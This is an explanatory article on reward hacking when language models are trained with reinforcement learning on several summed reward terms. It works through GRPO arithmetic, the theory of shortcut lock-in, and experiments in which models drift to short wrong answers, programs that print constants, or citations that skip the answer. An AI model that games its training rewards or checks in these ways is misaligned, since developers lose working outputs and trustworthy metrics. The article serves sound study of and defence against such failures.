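# Reward hacking and conflicting reward terms in multi-objective reinforcement learning of language models

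## What does it mean to train a language model on several rewards at once?

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own attempts, while ordinary supervised training needs examples of the right answer. Language models go through it late in training, after they have learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm makes the better-graded responses more likely. Developers usually care about more than one property of a response. A program should pass its tests, but it should also be readable, reasonably short and free of security holes. So they score each property separately and, in most cases, add the scores into one number that the algorithm tries to increase. That number can go up even as the programs pass fewer tests. Training can also swing back and forth or break down, even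 when each score makes sense alone.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the only randomness in this process comes from the model's own sampling, because each new token is just added to the text so far. The model normally receives a score only when the response is complete, so the score does not distinguish good tokens from bad ones.

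Much of the work on combined rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and freeze a copy of the current policy.
2. Sample a group of responses to each prompt from the frozen copy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt.
3. Score every response.
4. Turn each score into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group.
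5. Adjust the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative one less probable. Then start again with the updated policy.

For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network about as large as the policy to estimate the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead, which saves the memory that the second network would need.

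In the last step, the algorithm computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and multiplies that ratio by the advantage. It also clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that moving a token's probability beyond the band in a single round brings no further gain. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a program passes its tests but contains one insecure line, and its total score is above the group's average, the update makes the insecure line more likely along with the rest of the program.

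The *KL penalty* is a term proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a *reference model*, a fixed copy of the model usually taken from before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β scales the penalty (*DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04). GRPO subtracts the penalty from the training objective rather than from the individual rewards, so the advantages do not include it.

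### Where the scores come from

Each score is a *reward term*. The terms that take the least computation are programmatic checks, such as whether the final answer matches the known one, whether the output follows the required format, or whether the code passes its unit tests. For code, developers can add static analysers, which inspect a program without running it and can report security warnings or style faults. Yang and colleagues also list a check that compares the generated program's syntax tree (its grammatical structure) with that of a reference solution.

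Other properties have no such check. For these, developers can use a learned reward model, which is trained on many human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, or they can use a second language model as a judge. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write long research answers, gives the judge a list of concrete criteria for each question, and the judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Well-defined criteria are meant to leave less room for the judge's biases. Judges can favour longer answers, for example, and a developer who adds a brevity term alongside such a judge has two reward terms that conflict from the start.

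Developers also trust some reward terms more than others. For its reasoning training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) summed an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. It used no learned reward models for this training because its developers had seen them exploited during large-scale training.

### Adding the terms into one number

GRPO needs one reward per response. The usual way to get it is the *weighted sum*

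$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r_k$ the $k$-th reward term and $w_k$ its weight. The same formula covers judged criteria, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out: each criterion is a term with its own weight.

The weights average one in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) and sum to one in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026). This difference has no effect under GRPO, because multiplying every weight by the same factor also multiplies the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the factor cancels. The range of each reward does matter. In a tool-calling task from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1, so with equal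 weights correctness can move the sum six times as far as format can.

In an invented example of the calculation, the policy writes four programs for one prompt. Each program earns a point for passing all the tests, a point if the static analyser reports no security warning, and a point for staying within a length limit. Each reward has a weight of 1.

| Program | Tests | No warnings | Length | Sum | Advantage |
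|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clean, but long | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.78 |
| B: a short stub that fails the tests | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.78 |
| C: correct, but long and insecure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.26 |
| D: fails on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |

The mean is 1.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.957. (The sample version divides by $G-1$, as the worked figures in *GDPO* imply; dividing by $G$ would make every advantage about 15% larger.) The update makes A and B more likely by the same amount and makes C less likely, although C works and B does not. The arithmetic is correct, but with three equal weights a working program is worth exactly as much as a short one, so B outscores C by collecting two points that are easier to earn than C's one.

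Doubling the weight on tests changes the sums to 3, 2, 2 and 0, and the advantages to +0.99, +0.20, +0.20 and −1.39. C now gains probability, but only as much as B. The weight on tests must exceed 2 for the working program to rank above the stub. If all four programs had earned the same sum, each advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

Developers often rank their reward terms, at least informally. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts helpfulness and safety, which may have equal standing, with correctness and response length, where length should stay subordinate. When terms are ranked, the term for what matters most is the *primary reward*, and the term for a desirable extra is an *auxiliary reward*. A plain weighted sum distinguishes the two only by the size of their weights.

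### What a sum leaves out

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes training on several rewards as several maximisation problems that share one policy. In general, no policy solves them all at once, and summing the rewards is a workaround. The best possible result is a policy on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no reward term can improve without another getting worse. Suppose one policy passes tests on 80% of prompts and keeps 30% of its programs within the length limit, a second manages 70% and 60%, and a third 60% and 50%. The third is off the front because the second beats it on both measures. The figures alone don't determine which of the first two is better.

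Choosing weights is one way to pick a point on the front, and repeating training with many different weights approximates the whole front. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) notes that this method may miss solutions where the front is not convex. For example, three candidate responses might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two terms. The third response is on the front because neither of the others beats it on both terms. But if the weights sum to one, the better of the two extremes always earns at least 0.5 and the compromise always earns 0.4, so no weights will select the compromise. A policy that gives each extreme half the time averages 0.5 on both terms, which looks like balance in a training log even though no user receives a balanced answer.

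### Three situations that all get called conflict

Sometimes no response can satisfy both reward terms. Suppose the task is to write a function that runs whatever shell command the user types, but the static analyser flags every call to a shell. Any program that passes the tests will then trigger a warning. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe this with a *compatibility* parameter η, the chance that a response satisfies both terms. When η = 0, no training algorithm can remove the conflict, so someone has to choose between the terms or change one of them.

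In other cases, some responses satisfy both terms, but one term is far easier to earn. Many mathematics problems have correct solutions shorter than 200 tokens, the limit Li and colleagues use for a brevity reward, but a model that cannot yet solve the problem can still be brief immediately. Their analysis captures this difficulty with a second parameter, the *primary success rate* ρ, which is how often a response that pursues the primary reward earns it, excluding cases where the response earns both rewards together. When η is above zero and ρ is low, the policy does not have to sacrifice correctness to be brief, but it finds the auxiliary reward long before the primary one.

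The word also describes the update itself. Each term has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise that term fastest. Fang and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when their inner product is negative:

$$g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$$

When the gradients of two reward terms have a negative dot product, a small step along either gradient lowers the other term. Whether this happens depends on the current parameters and batch of responses, so it can change from one update to the next.

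Two reward terms can also have agreeing gradients when no response earns both. Suppose a policy chooses among three responses, of which one earns only the first term, one earns only the second, and one earns neither. Early in training, when the worthless response has 90% of the probability and the other two have 5% each, the terms' gradients with respect to the logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) have a positive inner product, because both mostly take probability away from the worthless response. Later, when the worthless response has 10% and the others have 45% each, the inner product is negative. Agreeing gradients early in a run are therefore weak evidence that two terms are compatible, and opposing gradients do not prove that they are incompatible.

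### When is a bad result a hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It involves two reward functions: the *true reward*, which expresses what people want, and the *proxy*, on which the system trains. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy π. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the two rewards put in opposite orders:

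$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from policy π to policy π′ then raises the training reward but makes the intended result worse. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner when cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms produce this reversal, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

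Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition of hackability is too restrictive to pick out reasonable proxies, and argues that a good definition also needs a threshold of true reward below which an outcome counts as hacking. The objection seems right in practice, because knowing that a harmful policy change exists gives little indication of whether training will produce it.

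The definition's symmetry causes more trouble when there are several reward terms. The condition still holds if the two reward functions are swapped, so it doesn't identify either one as the true reward. Correctness and brevity, for example, are a hackable pair under this definition, since one policy may be correct more often and another brief more often. But the brief policy counts as hacking correctness only if someone has specified that correctness was the goal.

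Li and colleagues make this dependence exact. They compare two behaviours. One favours the auxiliary reward: it always earns that reward, and earns the primary one with probability η. The other favours the primary reward: it earns both with probability η, and in the remaining cases earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ. As long as η and ρ are both below one, an equal-weight sum ranks the auxiliary-favouring behaviour higher. Now suppose the developer's real valuation is $w_P$ for the primary reward and a smaller $w_A$ for the auxiliary one. By that valuation the primary-favouring behaviour is better by

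$$(1 - \eta)(\rho \, w_P - w_A)$$

and the sum's choice is a hack exactly when $\rho \, w_P > w_A$. Let correctness be worth 0.7 and brevity 0.3. If the model can solve the problems 90% of the time when it tries, then 0.63 exceeds 0.3 and a drift to short wrong answers is a hack. If it can solve only 20% of them, 0.14 is less than 0.3, and by the developer's own valuation the short answers are the better result. A developer who values correctness alone has $w_A = 0$, and any chance of solving the problems makes the same drift a hack.

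A policy on the Pareto front can still be useless. One that always gives a wrong answer in eight tokens may be on the front, since no other policy gives shorter answers. A fall in one reward term is also not necessarily a failure. If training lowers a coding model's test pass rate from 80% to 70% but raises the share of its programs without security warnings from 40% to 90%, a company that handles payments may prefer the result. But the same change is reward hacking if the purpose was to pass tests and the warnings disappeared because the programs stopped doing anything.

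Yuan and colleagues call it *aggregation-induced reward hacking* when the fault lies in how the reward terms are combined, though each term may be valid on its own. Both this name and the broader "reward hacking" apply only when the training reward rises. If the weighted sum falls or swings from step to step, an unstable optimiser is the more likely cause, and choosing better rewards may not fix it.

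## How can a sum of sound rewards be exploited?

A weighted sum of rewards can fail even when every term measures something worthwhile. Yuan and colleagues trace the failure to two steps. First, different kinds of response receive the same total reward, so the update treats them alike. Then the kind that the policy can produce most easily dominates the samples, and the reward term that is harder to satisfy loses its influence on training.

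### From equal totals to a shortcut

A response's *reward profile* is the list of separate scores it earns. Yuan and colleagues use the term *profile aliasing* for different profiles that have the same total, like those of the working program and the failing stub that both scored 2 in the previous section. Aliasing does little harm by itself, because the update does not favour either response. But a model can learn to put its answer inside the right tags much faster than it can improve at mathematics. If a correct answer and a correct format each earn one point, most of the points available early in training are for the tags.

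*Shortcut lock-in* is their name for what follows. Take an invented group of eight responses, seven of which are wrong but well formatted and within the length limit, with the profile (0, 1, 1) for accuracy, format and length. The eighth is correct, but its advantage depends on the other two terms:

| Eighth response | Profile | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted, within the limit | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | +2.47 |
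| Correct, badly formatted, within the limit | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Correct, badly formatted, too long | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −2.47 |

Responses that do everything right still get a large positive advantage, so the policy can recover if it samples enough of them, but it samples fewer as the shortcut spreads. If all problems are equally hard, about 9% of groups of eight contain no correct answer when the policy's accuracy is 25.8%, and 47% contain none when it is 9.0%. Every response in such a group scores zero on accuracy, so the accuracy term has no effect on the update.

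### Five steps of a mathematics run

Those two accuracy figures come from a run that Yuan and colleagues use to diagnose the problem. They trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, with groups of eight responses of up to 3,000 tokens each. A response earned one point if its final answer matched the reference and another if its reasoning and answer were in the required tags. The length reward was 1 up to 2,800 tokens and fell linearly to 0 at 3,000. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses with the profile (0, 1, 1), which had wrong answers but full format and length rewards, came to dominate the samples, and responses became much shorter.

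The responses became surprisingly short, given that this length reward gives nothing extra for brevity. An answer of 50 tokens and one of 2,500 receive the same point. The responses probably shortened because one that reaches the 3,000-token limit loses both auxiliary points, since it is too long and never closes its tags. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation for why format and length scores drop together on harder problems. Cutting the reasoning short secures both points, so the two auxiliary terms overlap heavily and their sum gives almost double the reward for finishing in time.

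After a full epoch of training, the benchmark results show the same pattern for only one of the two models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, and its accuracy on AIME, the hardest of them, fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. Its format score rose from 25.6% to 94.4%, so the average of the three criteria rose from 46.0 to 75.4. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved in accuracy, from 8.5% to 15.9%, with the same rewards and weights. It had little accuracy to lose, and because it rarely followed the format at first, it may well have gained from learning to finish its answers. Each result comes from a single run. Yuan and colleagues did not train either model on accuracy alone, so their results do not show whether DeepSeek would have improved more without the auxiliary terms.

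They also trained models to answer questions from three retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citation quality. On the ELI5 questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8 as its citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7. In one example of this shortcut, the response cites the passage that contains the answer, the name "Rob Davies", but describes a government department and never gives the name. On the ASQA questions, both scores rose. All the scores also rose in a third setting, where one learned reward model graded helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Those three scores are strongly correlated, so it is hard to raise one at another's expense. But the same reward model did the final evaluation, so a flaw common to all three scores would not have shown up.

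### When the shortcut has the highest expected sum

In the mathematics run, a response that satisfies all three terms still earns more than the shortcut. Li and colleagues analyse a harder case, in which neglecting the primary reward gives the highest expected sum. Their model has one prompt, two yes-or-no rewards and three behaviours. Two of the behaviours are those from the previous section, which favour the auxiliary and the primary reward, and the third earns nothing. The compatibility η is the chance of earning both rewards. When the primary-favouring behaviour does not earn both, it earns the primary reward with probability ρ, the primary success rate.

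Suppose η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and the training reward is the average of the two terms:

| Outcome | Training reward | Chance under auxiliary-favouring behaviour | Chance under primary-favouring behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exactly one reward | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The auxiliary-favouring behaviour earns 0.55 on average and the primary-favouring one 0.505. The gap comes entirely from the 9% of attempts in which the model tries to solve the problem and fails. For any rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike, the gap is

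$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the training reward for one success and $f(0,0)$ the training reward for none. Now let the developer's true reward be 0.9 times the primary term plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one. The auxiliary-favouring behaviour is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The primary-favouring behaviour solves the problem 91% of the time and is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.83. A policy that switches from the second figure to the first gains 0.045 in training reward and loses 0.64 in true reward.

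Li and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that GRPO makes this switch from any starting point. The theorem covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them interchangeably, never lowers the combined reward when either one rises, and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. It requires η and ρ to be below one and each group to have at least two responses. If the policy follows GRPO's average update, the probability of the auxiliary-favouring behaviour goes to 1.

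The proof compares the two behaviours under the same random outcomes. With probability η, both earn every reward. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring behaviour always earns a single reward, while the primary-favouring behaviour earns it only with probability ρ. The auxiliary-favouring behaviour's total reward is therefore never lower and sometimes higher. With the other responses in the group held fixed, a higher reward never lowers a response's GRPO advantage, so the auxiliary-favouring behaviour has the higher average advantage throughout training.

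The behaviour with the highest advantage doesn't necessarily gain probability at every step. The size of the average update to a behaviour is its advantage times its current probability, so a common behaviour can grow faster than a rare one with a higher advantage. Li and colleagues computed the case above from a start in which the useless behaviour had 50% of the probability, the primary-favouring one 45% and the auxiliary-favouring one 5%. The primary-favouring behaviour rose at first, because it and the auxiliary-favouring one were both taking probability from the useless one. A developer who watched only this part of the run would have seen the true reward improve. Once the useless behaviour had nearly disappeared, the auxiliary-favouring behaviour, which had the higher advantage of the remaining two, had to gain at the other's expense because GRPO's advantages average to zero. It passed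 99% after 10,235 iterations.

The theorem does not cover how long the switch takes, which can be very long when the gap is small. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the switch took about a million iterations from one starting point. If ρ = 1, there is no gap, and the model ends up with whichever of the two rewarded behaviours was more likely at the start.

Several of the theorem's assumptions are far from real training. The policy is a table of three probabilities for a single prompt, and the analysis leaves out sampling noise, clipping and the KL penalty. It also omits per-term normalisation, which can give the two kinds of single success different advantages within one group. Two other simplifications matter more. The success rate ρ is fixed, although training is meant to raise it, and the analysis includes no behaviour that reasons briefly and often gets the right answer. In the worked case, a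 behaviour that always kept within the length limit and solved the problem 30% of the time would earn 0.65, more than either of the other two behaviours. A plain sum would then favour concise reasoning over guessing, if the policy could find it.

The outcome is also not always a hack. Under the condition in the previous section, a developer who weights the two rewards at 0.9 and 0.1 loses from the switch only if ρ is above 1/9, and a developer who values them equally never loses from it.

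### Correctness plus one easy reward

Li and colleagues then trained real models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 500 steps on correctness plus one auxiliary reward. For mathematics, they used hard problems, limited each response to 512 tokens, and tested on 1,498 held-out problems. For programming, they kept only problems whose human solution needs at least 10 milliseconds on a large input, which left 3,741 for training and 185 for testing. None of the runs below used a KL penalty. The table gives *pass@4*, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, after training on correctness alone and on the equal-weight average of the two rewards.

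| Auxiliary reward | Can a correct response earn it? | 1.7B, correctness alone | 1.7B, average | 4B, correctness alone | 4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under 200 tokens | Yes | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative final answer | On about 5% of problems | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Program runs in under 60 ms | Yes | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Program exits in under 3 ms | No | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

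With the brevity reward, both models ended up writing answers of about 9 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the 1.7B model trained on correctness worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while the one trained on the average of correctness and brevity gave only a boxed 1. The 4B model trained on the average was correct on 20.7% of single attempts and had a pass@4 of 22.0%, so it must have given much the same guess each time. It still did well by the training reward, as its correctness and brevity rates on held-out problems averaged 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on correctness alone.

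Rewarding negative answers raised their share to nearly 100%. Adding the speed reward cut the 1.7B model's average running time from 359 to 12 milliseconds, mostly because the model wrote fast programs that were wrong. The 4B model's pass@4 fell below the untrained model's 0.459, but 20.1% of its programs were both correct and faster than the human solution, compared with 16.4% after training on correctness alone. When the auxiliary reward was for exiting within 3 milliseconds, 98% of the smaller model's programs did so, and none of its attempts solved a test problem. One program from that run prints a constant without reading its input.

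When Li and colleagues used three rewards at once (correctness, brevity and negative answers), the policy learned the auxiliary behaviours one after the other, starting with brevity. Single-attempt accuracy ended at 1.6% for the smaller model and 1.8% for the larger one.

Whether the brevity runs count as hacking depends on how the developer values correctness and brevity. The 4B model trained on correctness alone solved 50.3% of problems per attempt and kept 19.9% of answers under the length limit. Trained on the average of the two rewards, it solved 20.7% and kept all of its answers under the limit. If the two weights add to one, the second model has the higher weighted sum once brevity has more than about 27% of the weight (18% for the 1.7B model). This is mainly a reason to distrust a weighted sum as a measure of what the developer values. Few people want a short wrong answer, so brevity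 matters mostly when the answer is right, and no pair of weights on two separate terms can express that.

### How far the experiments carry

All the auxiliary rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments are synthetic. No developer would purposely reward negative answers or programs that exit at once. These rewards simulate a bug in a grader, and they show how completely GRPO can exploit one even when a working correctness reward has equal weight. The limits on length and running time are closer to ordinary practice, but they are severe. Responses in the correctness-only runs averaged over 300 tokens, so correct solutions often exceeded the 200-token limit, and a response of 201 tokens earned no more for brevity than one of 500.

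The 512-token cap probably made things worse. Before training, the two models averaged 479 and 497 tokens per response, so many responses must have hit the cap before reaching an answer. Their accuracy per attempt was 6.8% and 4.9%. At these success rates, and with a 0.9 to 0.1 valuation, a short guess is the better choice. It is a loss only compared with the 31% and 50% accuracy that the same models reached when trained on correctness alone. The brevity reward therefore did most of its damage by stopping the models from learning to solve the problems, which a theorem with a fixed ρ cannot describe.

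Stronger starting models did better with brevity. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 55% of an easier set of problems before training, learned under the equal-weight average to reason within a 128-token limit. Its accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 under correctness-only training. The three-behaviour model leaves out this kind of concise reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same problems, collapsed to bare answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with a 4,096-token cap and a 512-token brevity limit. Its median response length dropped to 9 tokens early in training, recovered, and then oscillated until the end, when its accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone.

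Scale did not protect in the same way against the reward for negative answers. The 30B model's accuracy stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 0.044, a collapse that would not have appeared in a short pilot run. A collapse may also not show clearly in accuracy when the task is too hard for the model. On the harder problems, Llama-3.2-3B ended with a median response of 8 tokens and an accuracy of 0.172, not far below the 0.201 it reached with the correctness reward alone.

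Evidence from outside these controlled set-ups is more limited but consistent with them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, describes an agent trained on a linear reward with five terms: correctness, grounding in sources, cost, redundancy and valid actions. Training worked until around step 1302, when accuracy began to fall while the behavioural scores and the total reward kept rising. All five terms were meant to improve the agent, and none was a planted flaw. *Think Right* (2025), which trains models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the problem, reports that favouring shorter responses in an early experiment sharply reduced both length and accuracy. Its final design softened the length reward and gave it only for correct answers. Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, uses a similar condition, while Yuan and colleagues'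 AMRP changes the reward weights during training.

The failure seems to be a real risk in ordinary training when the auxiliary term is much easier to satisfy than the primary one, and giving up on the primary one makes it easier still. The near-total collapses are weaker evidence of how bad a typical case would be, because those experiments used equal weights, hard cut-offs and, in half the settings, rewards that correct responses could rarely or never earn.

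### When an extra term closes a loophole

A single reward can also be hacked, and adding terms may then help. *RLAR* (2026), which builds reward systems for training on several tasks, compares its method with learned reward models used alone. Policies trained with three of these reward models scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because they put every answer in a box even where the instructions asked for a different marker. Models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote responses 30% longer than those of models trained partly on rule-based rewards. These rewards failed to penalise the wrong format or favoured long answers, so a separate format check or length term would supply information they lacked.

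A reward for correctness alone can also be exploited. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained only on the final outcome stopped reasoning and cut its responses to almost nothing. Adding a reward for reasoning steps without a length penalty made responses grow without limit, while adding both terms kept the length steady. An added term preserved reasoning here but removed it in the mathematics runs above, because different behaviours were easiest under the two rewards.

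Tests of composite penalties as a defence are small so far. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, work on multiple-choice medical questions, where earlier research had found two loopholes. Models put the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or wrote their reasoning outside the section meant for it. The composite reward subtracts a penalty for each:

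$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The binary reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. $P_{\text{answer}}$ applies when the reasoning section is too close in meaning to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for too many words before the reasoning section.

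This sum is safer because a correct answer with proper reasoning can avoid both penalties on every question, whereas a correct solution to a hard mathematics problem may not fit in 200 tokens. Using penalties instead of bonuses makes no difference, since a fixed deduction for a violation ranks responses exactly as an equal bonus for avoiding it would. The weights also help. If the fixed structural penalty is 1, a correct answer that incurs both penalties in full still scores 0.2, while a wrong answer with no penalties scores 0. In Li and colleagues' brevity runs, a short wrong answer and a long correct one earned the same reward.

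Tarek and Beheshti trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200. Qwen2.5-3B gave hacked responses 5% of the time when trained with the penalties and 23% of the time without them. Its accuracy was 40% with the penalties and 34% without, a difference that could easily be chance with so few questions. Llama 3.2-3B's hacking rate was 6% with the penalties (about 12 responses) and 11% without (about 22). Before this training, the original Llama model had a rate of only 3%.

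These rates probably overstate the benefit, because the study measures hacking with the same phrase comparison and word count that define the penalties. A model that learned to leak its answer in different wording would not be counted as hacking. Fifteen people also compared responses and preferred the penalised Llama model to the original, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties because the comparison left out the model trained without them. On medical questions from a different dataset, the penalties lowered Qwen's hacking rate from 45% to 20% with no change in accuracy. Llama's hacking rate on those questions was higher with the penalties (36%) than without them (32%), and its accuracy was lower (15% compared with 20%).

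A longer list of reward terms still covers only the faults that someone thought to include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways a policy can exploit a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model checks. Sometimes the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet, which happens less with a stronger judge. A policy can also learn to meet the listed criteria while getting worse at things the list omits, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Strong judges in the study preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model when they compared overall quality without it.

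## How does normalising rewards within a group distort the sum?

GRPO adds the reward terms together and then normalises the total. Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on a similar scale when there is only one reward. With a sum, the result also depends on how much each term varies within the group and whether the terms rise and fall together, neither of which reflects how much the developer values each term.

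### One point or two, same advantage

The smallest case has two responses to a prompt and two binary rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. If one response gets neither reward and the other gets one, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.7071, and the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the better response gets both rewards instead, the mean and standard deviation double, and the advantages do not change. Liu and colleagues use this case to motivate GDPO. They count six possible pairs of totals but only two sets of advantages, ±0.7071 when the totals differ and zero when they are equal.

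Normalisation removes a distinction between prompts. The better response still gains probability in both groups, but the policy moves no further on a prompt where the better response earned two rewards than on one where it earned a single reward.

A variant called Dr. GRPO restores the distinction by not dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues calculate that in larger groups this change adds only a few distinct advantage values, while normalising each term separately adds many. The count alone is a weak argument for separate normalisation, because random noise would also produce more distinct values, and the extra differences help only if they favour better responses.

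### The term that varies most

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For a very large group, they show that

$$\text{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{l \neq k} \text{Cov}(r_k, r_l)}{\sigma \, \sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of term $k$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. If the terms are uncorrelated, this is just $\sigma_k / \sigma$. For two such terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the more variable term almost entirely determines which responses gain probability.

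Terms on the same scale can also differ in standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the group earns a binary reward, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the group earns it. Suppose 5% of responses are correct and 50% are brief, with no correlation between the two. The correctness reward then has a standard deviation of 0.22 and a correlation of 0.40 with the advantage, while the brevity reward has a standard deviation of 0.50 and a correlation of 0.92. So at the start of training, a correctness reward on hard problems is hard to earn and also has little influence on the advantage.

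MO-GRPO normalises each term within the group before adding. If $r_{k,i}$ is the score of response $i$ on term $k$, its advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{MO}} = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

With $K$ uncorrelated terms, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two terms. Multiplying a term by ten or adding a constant to it has no effect, so developers can combine rewards without first matching their ranges. For the same reason, a weight has to multiply the normalised term rather than the raw reward.

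The main test was translation from English into Japanese and Chinese. For Japanese, one reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of accuracy, and the other was a readability score, which varied more throughout training. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60. When asked to translate one passage into easy Japanese, the model wrote simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and BLEURT was 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, and preferred the GRPO model's to the original's 35.6% of the time. MO-GRPO had the highest win rate in all five combinations of model and language.

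The readability score is flawed because it rewards English, and normalisation only limited how far the policy exploited this. The win rates are also hard to explain from the rewards. For Qwen2.5-3B, MO-GRPO left BLEURT at 0.67 and moved readability from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. That preference must have depended on something the average scores hardly capture.

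Ichihara and colleagues also simulated a policy choosing among 50 options, with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO. But the same option had the highest average for all three rewards, so the simulation shows that a noisy term can slow learning and gives little evidence about terms that conflict.

### Correlated terms change what a point is worth

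The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of terms:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big) = \sum_k \sum_l \text{Cov}(r_k, r_l)$$

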